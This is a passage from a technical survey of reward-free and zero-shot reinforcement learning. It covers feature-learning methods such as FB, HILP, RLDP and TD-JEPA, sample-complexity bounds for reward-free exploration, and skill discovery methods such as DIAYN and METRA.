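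Choosing features by how well the resulting Q-functions satisfy the Bellman equation does not work. Ollivier proves that, for random goals and Gaussian rewards, the expected squared Bellman error depends only on the number of features. The corridor has six state-action pairs, so any two independent features give an expected error of 4, whether or not they are useful.

The theorem about the best features holds only for policies near the reference policy, with an error of order $1/T^2$. Ollivier says it is unclear how far the approximation extends in practice, and gives no algorithm for learning the features. The analysis describes one small improvement to existing behaviour, whereas FB tries to learn an optimal policy for every task vector.

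### What a projected reward assumes

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) removes the restriction to small changes and lets the agent learn any policy for each task vector $z$. Because the agent's features may capture only part of a reward, many rewards share the same $z$. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over these rewards equals its return on their average. The best policy for $z$ is therefore the optimal policy for the average reward.

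Under a white-noise prior, where the reward in each state is independent Gaussian noise, that average is the weighted sum of the features. The part of the reward that the features miss is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. This justifies the usual method of projecting a reward linearly onto the features and then acting optimally for the projection. For given features, no other policies do better on average under this prior.

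The recipe can be wrong under a different prior. With the features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), the rewards that share a description with "middle cell only" all have the form $(1/3+c,\ 1/3-2c,\ 1/3+c)$. White noise makes $c$ and $-c$ equally likely, so these rewards average to 1/3 in every cell. But if the agent knew that every task was a single goal, the second weight alone would identify the goal, since it is 1/2 for the left-hand cell, 0 for the middle and −1/2 for the right. The agent therefore has enough information to find the middle cell, and fails only because it reconstructs the reward linearly from the weights. Ollivier gives a general version of this counterexample.

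The second paper also covers a prior that favours smooth rewards. Under this prior, a reward is less likely the more it changes between successive states in the data, which is the same quantity that Laplacian features keep small. The agent must then project rewards using a matching measure of distance, which it can estimate from the data.

The optimal features can depend on very few states. Suppose an agent can reach any state and stay there, has a discount factor near 1, and may keep only one feature. Under any Gaussian prior over rewards, the best feature is positive at one state, negative at another, and 0 everywhere else. The agent compares the rewards at those two states and goes to the better one. A smoother prior only moves the two states farther apart, because nearby states would have similar rewards.

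In a corridor of a hundred cells, with the same white-noise prior and a discount factor near 1, the two analyses lead to opposite features. The agent should keep a gradual slope from one end to the other if it may change its behaviour only slightly, but two spikes if it may go straight to a cell and stay. So it is risky to treat the first theorem as a general argument for smooth features.

Ollivier takes the spikes as a sign that Gaussian priors don't match the tasks people care about, and proposes training on a mixture of dense and sparse rewards. The paper gives algorithms for this but no experiments, and leaves open how much mixing would help. Ollivier also concludes that there is no reason to expect FB to be optimal when the prior is known. FB is designed to represent the long-term dynamics of many policies faithfully, which Ollivier considers more like learning a world model than preparing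 for particular rewards.

### Features that measure travel time

Practical methods mostly choose an objective for the features and leave the prior implicit. Behavioral foundation models are agents that pretrain without task rewards and return a policy when given a reward. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) describe feature learning as what distinguishes these models from one another.

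Hilbert foundation policies (HILP), the 2024 method of Park and colleagues, turn states into points whose distances match travel times. If $d^*(s,g)$ is the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$, the ideal features satisfy

$$d^*(s,g)=\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(g)\rVert.$$

In the corridor, one feature with the values 1, 0 and −1 does this exactly. In larger worlds, the agent learns the features by training to reach goals on recorded data. It receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, and it estimates the value as the negative distance between two points.

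The agent then learns one policy for every direction $z$ in the feature space, with a reward of $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$ per step. To reach a goal, it chooses the direction from its current point to the goal's point. For any other reward, it finds $z$ by regression, as with successor features. Park and colleagues prove that moving towards the goal's point is optimal if the errors in the distances and movements are small enough.

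Such a map doesn't always exist. Distance on the map is the same in both directions, but on a three-cell ring where the robot can only move clockwise, cell 2 is one step from cell 1 and cell 1 is two steps from cell 2. A junction of three short corridors has no such map either, even though movement is symmetric. Each pair of ends is two steps apart and each end is one step from the centre, so the centre would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs. Park and colleagues acknowledge both failures and treat the learned features as an approximation.

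They added a simple planning step to reduce this problem. The agent searches recorded states for one roughly halfway to the goal and heads there first. It can repeat the search to find a closer subgoal. In one of the largest mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, planning raised HILP's score from 21 to 59 out of 100. A method built specifically for reaching goals scored 41, while FB and Laplacian features scored 0. HILP also had the best overall score on locomotion and robot-arm tasks with ordinary rewards, both with direct measurements of the robot's state and with images.

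### How features collapse

Another family of methods trains an encoder so that its output is easy to predict. In latent prediction, one network encodes the state as $\phi(s)$, and a second network predicts the encoding of a later state. Neither network has to reconstruct an image, so the encoder isn't directly trained to keep the wallpaper. But the encoder can again become constant, a failure called feature collapse, and its features can then express only constant rewards.

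In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) found that a milder form of this problem is also harmful. Their agent encodes a state, predicts the encodings of the next five states from the actions taken, and compares these predictions with encodings of the actual states, produced by a slowly changing copy of the encoder, as in FB training. The encodings did not become identical, but they grew more alike during training, which reduces the range of rewards their weighted sums can express.

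The remedy, regularised latent dynamics prediction (RLDP), adds to the prediction error a penalty like the one on FB's backward vectors:

$$\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top]-I\,\big\rVert_F^2.$$

This penalty is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the matrix of average feature products and the identity matrix. It is 0 only if every feature has a mean square of 1 over the data and the product of any two different features averages 0. An encoder that outputs (1, 1) in every cell of the corridor produces a matrix of four ones, and the two off-diagonal entries give a penalty of 2. Two features with values (1, 1, 1) and $\sqrt{1.5}\,(1,0,-1)$ across the three cells have no penalty.

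Orthogonality prevents the features from becoming copies of one another, but it doesn't determine which features to keep. The pair (1, 1, 1) and $(1,-2,1)/\sqrt2$ also has zero penalty. The choice between the two pairs depends on their prediction error. The pattern (1, −2, 1) has the same value at both ends of the corridor, but a step to the left leads to the middle from one end and into a wall from the other, so the agent can't predict the next value from the current value and the action. The slope gives each cell its own value, so the agent can make this prediction in every cell.

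Even a small weight on the penalty improved the results significantly. In a test with 512 features on 16 simulated movement tasks, RLDP averaged 586 out of 1,000, compared with 576 for FB and 170 for an untrained encoder. RLDP and FB differed much more on some individual tasks. FB scored 977 and RLDP 493 at making a two-legged walker flip, while RLDP scored 733 and FB 567 at making a four-legged robot jump.

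RLDP had a clearer advantage on narrow datasets, where it beat the other methods on five of six tasks. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to RLDP's training only on recorded actions. FB has to estimate where its own policies would lead, and they may choose actions missing from the data. Jajoo and colleagues also prove that a small training loss gives a nearly optimal policy, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

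### Predicting further ahead

RLDP predicts a few steps of recorded behaviour. TD-JEPA, a method by Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, predicts the long-term future under each of the agent's own policies. It uses two encoders, since a robot in a building may need joint positions and speeds for control but the layout of the rooms for describing tasks. The state encoder $\phi$ supplies the input, and the task encoder $\psi$ supplies the features for expressing rewards. A predictor $T$ reduces the error

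$$\big\lVert T(\phi(s),a,z)-\psi(s')-\gamma\,T(\phi(s'),a',z)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $a'$ is the action that policy $z$ would choose in the next state. This is the Bellman equation for successor features, so the predictor learns the successor features of $\psi$. A second predictor does the same with the encoders swapped.

Everything in this equation is learned, including the targets, so collapse is a particular concern. Bagatella and colleagues prove that an idealised version avoids it. If the predictors are linear and always reach their best values before the encoders change, the matrices $\phi^\top\phi$ and $\psi^\top\psi$ stay constant during training, so features that start out distinct remain distinct. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and the practical algorithm adds an orthogonality penalty. In their simplest form, the proofs that connect the method to the successor measure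 assume that every transition is as likely as its reverse, which is false for the rolling robot.

Bagatella and colleagues compared the main methods using similar networks and amounts of tuning. The first two rows of the table show average returns (out of 1,000) on movement tasks with broad data, and the last two show average success rates (%) on OGBench mazes and robot-arm tasks.

| Tasks and input | Laplacian | HILP | FB | RLDP | TD-JEPA |
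|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, direct measurements | 591 | 620 | 648 | 610 | 661 |
| Movement, images | 293 | 391 | 456 | 526 | 629 |
| OGBench, direct measurements | 15 | 38 | 39 | 27 | 38 |
| OGBench, images | 31 | 33 | 40 | 39 | 41 |

TD-JEPA clearly outperforms the other methods only on movement tasks with images. Its inventors ran the comparison, though they report that their set-up also improved the older methods. With direct measurements instead of images, FB does about as well as TD-JEPA. The averages also hide opposite strengths in HILP and FB. HILP succeeded in 20% of attempts at arranging two cubes, compared with 3% for FB. In a large maze with only short recorded runs to learn from, FB succeeded in 50% of attempts and HILP in 12%.

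FB's result there also casts doubt on its score of 0 in the mazes of Park and colleagues. The mazes and data differed, and Bagatella and colleagues gave every method a separate state encoder and a term that keeps policies close to recorded behaviour. Scores like these depend on the rest of the setup as well as the features, so they can't establish that one objective chooses the best features for unknown tasks.

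### What takes the place of the reward

Learning features requires no reward labels, but other choices help determine which features are kept, as a reward would have. These include the behaviour that produced the data and the prior over rewards, which the designer may state or leave implicit in an objective such as travel time. The discount factor also matters, and changing it moved the best wave in the long corridor from 14 cells to 44.

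The methods depend on the recorded behaviour in different ways. Laplacian features describe how the recorded policy tends to move, so a robot that habitually circles a room clockwise will learn different features from one that wanders at random. HILP aims for the shortest possible travel times, which don't depend on the robot's habits, but it can learn only routes that the data reveals. Bagatella and colleagues tested the difference by replacing TD-JEPA's predictions about its own policies with predictions about the recorded behaviour. On OGBench with images, where the recorded behaviour is often expert-like, the two versions did about equally well (42% and 41%). On movement tasks with images, where exploration algorithms had collected the data, the version that predicted recorded behaviour scored 582 and TD-JEPA scored 629.

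The data also determines which states have any influence. The regression that encodes a reward, the orthogonality penalty and even Ollivier's white-noise prior all use averages over recorded states, so a room that a robot has never entered affects none of them. The features may still take some value there, but nothing in training makes that value useful for describing a reward inside the room.

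## Exploring before any reward is known

To prepare an agent for unknown tasks, we need data that covers the environment before we know which parts will matter. Exploring at random can be very slow, because a random walk may take exponentially long to reach distant states. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much data an agent must collect to do well under any reward it is later given, a problem they called reward-free exploration.

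The need to explore before any reward is known arises wherever data is expensive to collect and the tasks or questions are chosen later. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that has to perform dozens of tasks and a clinical trial whose data researchers later reanalyse for outcomes that nobody specified at the start.

### Two phases

Unlike in earlier sections, the agent here acts in episodes of $H$ steps, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions. The dynamics may change from step to step, so $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ at step $h$.

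In the exploration phase, the agent runs a number of episodes and records states and actions, but receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the world. It receives a reward function $r$, with values between 0 and 1, and has to return a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}\big[V^*(s_1;r)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1;r)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state. The largest possible return is $H$, so with $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the agent may lose at most 1% of that maximum. With high probability, the guarantee must hold for all rewards at once, including one that an adversary designs after looking at the data. The sample complexity is the number of exploration episodes this takes.

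An easier variant assumes that the reward comes from a finite class that is chosen independently of the data and has size at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) calls this variant "reward-agnostic" and keeps "reward-free" for the harder problem. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

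### Reaching every state that matters

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data there. Jin and colleagues therefore ignore a state at step $h$ if every policy reaches it at that step with probability below $\delta=\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. Each of the $H$ steps has at most $S$ such states, and a mistake after reaching one loses at most $H$ in reward, so the total loss is at most $H\cdot S\cdot\delta\cdot H=\varepsilon/2$. With 100 states, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta$ is 0.000005, so the agent can ignore a state that it could reach only once in a million episodes. Jin and colleagues call the remaining states significant.

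To reach these states, the algorithm makes up its own rewards. For each state and step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to reach the state. An existing learning method, EULER, trains on each made-up reward for a fixed number of episodes, and the algorithm keeps every policy that EULER tried. It changes these policies only by making them choose a random action on reaching the target state, so that the data covers every action there.

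The agent then collects its dataset by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and following it for an episode. If $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the probability that such an episode contains action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{P_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le 2SAH$$

for every policy $\pi$, every action and every significant state. The policies trained for a state reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best policy does, which accounts for the 2. The random action accounts for $A$, and mixing in the policies for all the other states and steps accounts for $SH$.

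In the planning phase, the agent estimates the dynamics from how often each action in each state led to each next state. It can then apply any standard planning method to the estimated dynamics and the new reward. With enough data, every policy has nearly the same value in the estimated world as in the real one, whatever the reward. If those two values never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ and the planner finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the estimated world, that policy is within $3\varepsilon$ of the best in the real one.

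This agent prepares for every reward by building a world model. The model does not have to be accurate everywhere, because errors in states that no policy can reach hardly change any return.

### The price of serving every reward

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, saved a factor of $H$ by dropping the separate search for each state. Their agent keeps an upper limit on how wrong its value estimates could be for any policy and any reward. It heads for wherever this limit is largest, and stops when the limit at the starting state falls to $\varepsilon/2$. Later work by Ménard and colleagues removed another factor of $H$, and the algorithm of Li and colleagues matches the result. The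 leading terms for the two problems are now

$$\text{finite class: }\ \frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{every reward: }\ \frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 states, serving every reward therefore costs about 100 times as much as serving a finite class, up to logarithms.

The second formula is the product of $HS^2A$ and $(H/\varepsilon)^2$. The first factor is roughly the number of unknown transition probabilities, since each combination of step, state and action has its own list of $S$ probabilities. The second factor depends on the accuracy demanded relative to the largest possible return. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) gives a result consistent with this reading. When the dynamics are the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1, its algorithm needs about $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and this number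 depends on $H$ only through logarithms.

The formula for a finite class has $HSA$ in place of $HS^2A$, as if each list of $S$ probabilities counted only once. An example shows why. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. A reward function chosen in advance gives a reward of 1 in 50 of the states and 0 in the rest, so the action is worth 0.5. The agent's estimate will typically be off by about 0.004, because errors in the individual frequencies mostly cancel. But if an adversary sees the data first and gives a reward of 1 in exactly the states that came up more often than expected, the errors in those states' frequencies all have the same sign, and the agent overestimates the action's value by about 0.04. Reducing this error to 0.004 takes 100 times as much data.

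The number of rewards matters for the same reason. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an algorithm for $N$ fixed rewards whose cost grows with $\log N$. A polynomial number of rewards therefore adds only a logarithmic factor. A state can either pay or not pay, which already gives $2^S$ possible rewards, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to $S$. In the bound of Kaufmann and colleagues, the extra $S$ appears directly, as a term added to the logarithm for the allowed probability of failure $p$:

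$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1p+S\Big).$$

### What a finite class saves

For a finite class of rewards, the leading term is the same as for a single reward known from the start, and no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. At high accuracy, hiding the reward until after exploration therefore requires almost no extra exploration if the class is small. The extra factor of $S$ comes from having to prepare for every reward.

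However, the saving requires a very small $\varepsilon$. The full bound of Li and colleagues has a second term, $H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$, which exceeds the leading term unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(HSA)^3$. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this threshold is about $1.6\times10^{-11}$. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) reduces the second term to $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$. The table gives the resulting numbers of episodes for the same world, without constants and logarithms.

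| Allowed loss $\varepsilon$ | Finite class, leading term | Finite class, second term | Every reward, leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $4\times10^7$ | $4\times10^9$ | $4\times10^9$ |
| 0.001 | $4\times10^{11}$ | $4\times10^{11}$ | $4\times10^{13}$ |
| 0.0001 | $4\times10^{13}$ | $4\times10^{12}$ | $4\times10^{15}$ |

The factor of 100 applies only to agents with a very small allowed loss. At an allowed loss of 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum return, the proven bound for a finite class is no better than the bound for every reward. A better algorithm may exist, and Ridel and Cohen acknowledge a remaining gap at low accuracy.

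The agents for a finite class usually estimate the dynamics too. Ridel and Cohen use the same procedure for both problems, except that they collect more episodes when the agent must serve every reward. The agent for a finite class therefore has a less precise world model. In the example with 100 next states, 10,000 trials leave the estimate of each 1% probability off by about a tenth of its size, while a million trials reduce the error to about a hundredth.

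Li and colleagues allow for this coarseness in two ways. During exploration, their algorithm sets the estimated transition probabilities to 0 for any action it has tried too rarely in a given state. When it plans, it subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly explored actions, which steers the policy towards what the data covers well.

Zhang, Ma and Singla had earlier given a model-free algorithm for the same finite-class problem, with a bound of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$. This bound has the same dependence on the number of states as the one obtained by estimating the dynamics, but it is larger by a factor of $H^2$.

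### Why no algorithm can do better

Jin and colleagues proved that reward-free exploration takes at least about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, even if the dynamics stay the same throughout the episode. Their argument uses a family of environments that are hard to tell apart.

The basic building block has one starting state and $2n$ final states. Each action leads to every final state with probability very close to $1/(2n)$, and the agent must learn the small deviations. A reward assigns a number to each final state, so the best action depends on which deviations favour the high-reward states. A good policy for one reward reveals little about the deviations, but good policies for exponentially many rewards are enough to identify which of exponentially many lists of transition probabilities the environment has. Learning that much takes at least about $nA/\varepsilon^2$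 episodes.

Next, Jin and colleagues place $n$ of these pieces at the ends of a branching tree, all leading to the same final states. The agent knows how to move through the tree, and when one piece has a reward of 1, the agent must go there and choose well. Any piece could have this reward, so the agent has to learn all of them, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by about $S$. In the last step of the construction, the agent stays in the final state it reaches and collects that state's reward for the remaining steps, so a small mistake loses about $H$ times as much reward. The agent therefore has to be $H$ times as accurate, which takes $H^2$ times as many episodes.

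That left a gap of one factor of $H$ for dynamics that change over time, and Li and colleagues conjectured that the missing factor was unavoidable. Ridel and Cohen proved this by changing the construction in two ways. Their agent can wait in the starting state before entering the tree, and the unknown probabilities differ from step to step. A reward can require the agent to leave at one particular time, and leaving at any other time lowers its total reward by at least 1. The agent therefore has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each of about $H$ departure times. The resulting lower bound, $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, matches the best algorithms up to logarithmic factors.

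In these worlds, an agent can serve every reward only if it has enough information to determine the transition probabilities closely. This is a worst-case result, so an easier world may need far less data. If the agent knows that every action has a fixed result, as on the ring, it must still learn the whole table of transitions, but one observation of each action in each state is enough.

### Even coverage is not enough

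A simpler idea is to visit all states as evenly as possible. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, measure evenness by the entropy of the distribution of visited states,

$$-\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log d_\pi(s),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Entropy is largest when all the shares are equal.

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round, it estimates how often the current collection visits each state and assigns higher rewards to less-visited states. A planner finds a good policy for this reward, and the algorithm adds it to the collection with a small weight. To explore, the agent picks one policy from the collection at random and follows it throughout. Hazan and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution of visited states has close to the highest achievable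 entropy. They adjust the collection's weights because entropy is a concave function of this distribution but not of the policy itself.

An agent can achieve high entropy and still miss a state it needs. Suppose entropy is measured only over the places where episodes end, and half of all episodes end in a hall whatever the robot does. In the other half, the robot can take a corridor that leads to one of 98 rooms with equal probability, or a lift that goes to the hall nine times out of ten and to a storeroom otherwise. A robot that always takes the lift reaches the storeroom in 5% of episodes. The entropy-maximising robot takes the lift with a probability of about $10^{-19}$, because most rides end in the hall, where too many episodes already end. If a later task gives reward only in the storeroom, this robot's data will be useless for that task.

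The guarantees need coverage relative to what is reachable. A state that some policy visits in 5% of episodes must appear in a reasonable share of the data, while a state that no policy can reach need not appear at all. Another objective achieves this by maximising the sum of logarithms,

$$\sum_{s,a,h}\log\mu_h(s,a),$$

where $\mu_h(s,a)$ is again the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches 0, so neglecting any reachable state is very costly. If $\mu^*$ maximises this sum, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

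$$\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{\mu_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h^*(s,a)}\le SAH.$$

Otherwise, shifting the mixture slightly towards $\pi$ would increase the sum. With the analogous objective for final places, the robot takes the lift in about 1% of the episodes where it has a choice. It then reaches the storeroom about once in 2,000 episodes, which is often enough to learn from.

Hazan and colleagues noted that an objective of this kind might force more even coverage than entropy does. Jin and colleagues later analysed it and found that a number of episodes proportional to $S^5$ is enough for their guarantee. Ridel and Cohen say the maximum-entropy approach requires this many, but Jin and colleagues explicitly don't claim that $S^5$ is necessary.

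Ridel and Cohen approach the same objective without calculating it. They give the agent a made-up reward of $1/(c+N)$ for an action it has taken $N$ times in a given state and step, where $c$ is a constant. One learning algorithm runs on these changing rewards throughout, so it can reuse its data instead of starting again for each target state. Deep-learning agents use similar exploration bonuses, but without these guarantees.

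### Replacing the number of states

A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for any bound that contains $S^2$. To remove $S$, researchers assume that the dynamics have a simpler structure. In a low-rank process, two vectors of length $d$ determine each transition probability:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

Here $\mu_h(s')$ is a vector for the next state, not the visiting probability above. The formula resembles the forward-backward factorisation but describes a single step rather than long-term visits.

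If the agent already knows $\phi$, the process is called linear. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper bound of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ for this case, with no dependence on the number of states or actions. The bound also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it covers a much smaller class of rewards than before. In a linear mixture process, the dynamics are instead a weighted combination of $d$ known components, and the agent only has to learn the weights.

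Cheng and colleagues study the harder case, in which the agent has to learn $\phi$ as well. With total rewards of at most 1, their algorithm needs about

$$\frac{H^3d^2A(d^2+A)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about $HdA/\varepsilon^2$. The number of actions matters here because an agent that doesn't know the features can't tell which actions are similar without trying them. If it knows the features, about $d$ well-chosen actions are enough to reveal the rest.

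With $d=10$, 4 actions and 10 steps, the upper bound is about 100,000 times the lower bound. Low-rank structure also does not improve the bound when there are few states. If the reward at each step is at most $1/H$, the tabular bound becomes $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which is lower than the low-rank bound until there are about 1,000 states. The low-rank bound does not grow with the number of states, so it is the lower of the two in larger environments.

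The algorithm of Cheng and colleagues learns a world model. It fits $\phi$ and $\mu$ to the observed transitions, calculates where its model could still be wrong, and explores there. Besides a near-optimal policy for any reward, it achieves accurate system identification, which means that for every policy $\pi$ and every step $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big\lVert\hat P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)-P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)\big\rVert_{TV}\le\varepsilon.$$

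The distance between the estimated and true distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of next states. The average is over the states that $\pi$ visits, so the model has to be accurate wherever some policy has a reasonable probability of going. *FLAMBE* (2020), which introduced an earlier algorithm for this problem, calls system identification a natural goal when there is no reward. An accurate model also gives the agent a representation it can use to plan for any known reward.

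Learning the full dynamics is optional here too. Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs*, learn the features and explore without fitting a complete model. However, Cheng and colleagues point out that the resulting bound uses a different measure of dimension, which can be exponentially larger than $d$. The bound also grows if some states are hard to reach.

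All these low-rank results assume that the designer supplies a set of candidate features that includes the correct ones. *FLAMBE* shows that low rank alone is not enough to remove the dependence on the number of states. For a robot with a camera, nobody can be sure that the candidate features include the correct ones.

### What the episode counts leave out

The tabular bounds assume that the agent observes its state exactly and that the designer has already divided the world into states. If that division includes ten wallpaper patterns, the number of states $S$ becomes ten times larger. The leading term then grows by a factor of 10 in the bound for a finite class of rewards and by a factor of 100 in the bound for every reward, even if no reward depends on the wallpaper. The theory doesn't explain how an agent could discover a better division. How easily a person can read the estimated dynamics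 also depends on the states the designer chose.

The bounds also count episodes, not memory or computation. An agent could keep its raw data and estimate the dynamics only when a reward arrives, so a small sample complexity doesn't determine what the agent stores before then.

Finally, every episode starts afresh, and the agent is not penalized for anything that happens during exploration. If the robot can reach the bottom of a staircase by falling, Jin and colleagues' algorithm will have it practise falling until it can reach the bottom reliably.

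## Pretraining controllers without rewards

The bounds on reward-free exploration assume that the agent can list its states and leave all its planning until the reward arrives. A robot with dozens of joints cannot list its states, and if it waited for the reward before planning, it would have to learn to walk before it could start its first task. Researchers who work with neural networks therefore pretrain a collection of skills, a world model for planning, or a single policy network that accepts task vectors.

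### Skills that an observer can tell apart

In skill discovery, an agent without a reward learns a set of policies that do different things. A skill is a policy with an extra input, the skill code $z$, which stays fixed for a whole episode. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, which trains skills so that each can be identified from the states it visits.

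At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a skill code at random and the agent follows that skill. A second network, the discriminator, examines each visited state and estimates the probability $q(z\mid s)$ that the agent was following skill $z$. The agent's reward is

$$r_z(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, a state that identifies the skill with certainty earns $\log 4\approx1.39$. A state that could equally well come from any skill earns 0, and a state that points to the wrong skill earns a negative reward. The discriminator learns to guess better while the agent learns to make guessing easier, so the two networks cooperate.

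Together they increase the mutual information between skills and states,

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S).$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing a state, and $H(Z\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The agent also gets a bonus for acting more randomly. A skill with random actions can stay recognisable only if its states are far from those of other skills, because otherwise the agent would sometimes enter their states by chance.

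A simulated half-cheetah discovered skills for running forwards and backwards at various speeds, doing flips and falling over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but not in a straight line. Skills may share states if they separate later. In a world where a hallway leads to a large room, the learned skills all went down the hallway and then spread out.

Eysenbach and colleagues picked the skill with the highest return on a new task and continued training it with that task's reward. This skill learned faster than a network with random initial weights in all three simulated bodies they tested. However, the comparison doesn't count the experience used for pretraining. Leaving it out is reasonable if reward-free experience is easy to collect or if many tasks use the same pretraining.

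### What a set of skills can cover

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that training more skills is not enough, in general, to prepare an agent for every task if the skills maximise mutual information.

They describe each policy by its state occupancy $\rho(s)$, the share of discounted time it spends in each state. For a reward that depends only on the state, the return is proportional to $\sum_s\rho(s)r(s)$. Any mixture of two achievable occupancies is also achievable, and the full set forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The return is linear in the occupancy, so for any reward at least one corner is optimal. Every corner is also optimal for some reward. An agent that only chooses among its skills therefore needs one at every corner to have an optimal skill for every reward.

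Mutual information favours only some of the corners. It equals

$$I(S;Z)=\sum_z p(z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_z\,\|\,\bar\rho\big),$$

where $\rho_z$ is the occupancy of skill $z$, $\bar\rho$ is the average over skills, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. Maximising this sum gives probability only to the policies that differ most from the average.

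Suppose a robot with poor navigation has three commands. Wherever it starts, each command sends it to one of three rooms with the probabilities in the table.

| Command | Kitchen | Workshop | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Mutual information is highest when the robot uses A half the time and B half the time. The average occupancy is then 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. A and B each have a divergence of 0.31 from this average, while C has a divergence of only 0.04, so the robot never uses C. If a later task gives a reward only in the storeroom, C is the best command, and A and B each yield half as much reward.

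Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. There can be as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners. With 100 states and 4 actions, that means at most 100 skills but up to about $10^{60}$ corners. A longer or continuous skill code doesn't help, since the extra codes produce copies of existing skills. Training one policy for each single-state goal also fails to cover every reward, as it did on the ring.

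The average occupancy of the skills is more useful than this suggests. Suppose the agent starts from occupancy $\rho$, and an adversary then picks the reward. The agent moves to a new occupancy $\rho'$, weighing the return it still loses against the distance it has to move. The theorem states that

$$\min_\rho\max_r\min_{\rho'}\Big[\text{regret}(\rho',r)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho'\,\|\,\rho)\Big]=\max_{p(z)}I(S;Z),$$

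where the regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return of $\rho'$. The best starting point is the average occupancy $\bar\rho$ of the skills that maximise mutual information. The robot can produce it by drawing a skill at random and following it. In the example, no achievable occupancy has a divergence of more than 0.31 from this average. If the robot started from command A instead, command B would have a divergence of 1.46.

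This result justifies the average only as preparation for the worst reward, and only when the agent can search directly over occupancies. It does not account for how much experience the agent would need to find out which occupancies it can achieve. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation idealised. A robot that adjusts network weights by trial and error may benefit from a different starting point.

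### Measuring skills by distance

Mutual information also doesn't account for the distance between the states that different skills reach. Two skills that hold an arm at slightly different angles score as well as two that run to opposite ends of a building, as long as the discriminator can tell the angles apart. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces the divergence in mutual information with a measure based on the number of steps needed to travel between states, the distance that HILP also uses.

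The encoder turns each state into a low-dimensional vector $\phi(s)$, constrained so that one step moves it a distance of at most 1. The skill code $z$ is a direction, and the agent's reward for each step is $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$, as in HILP.

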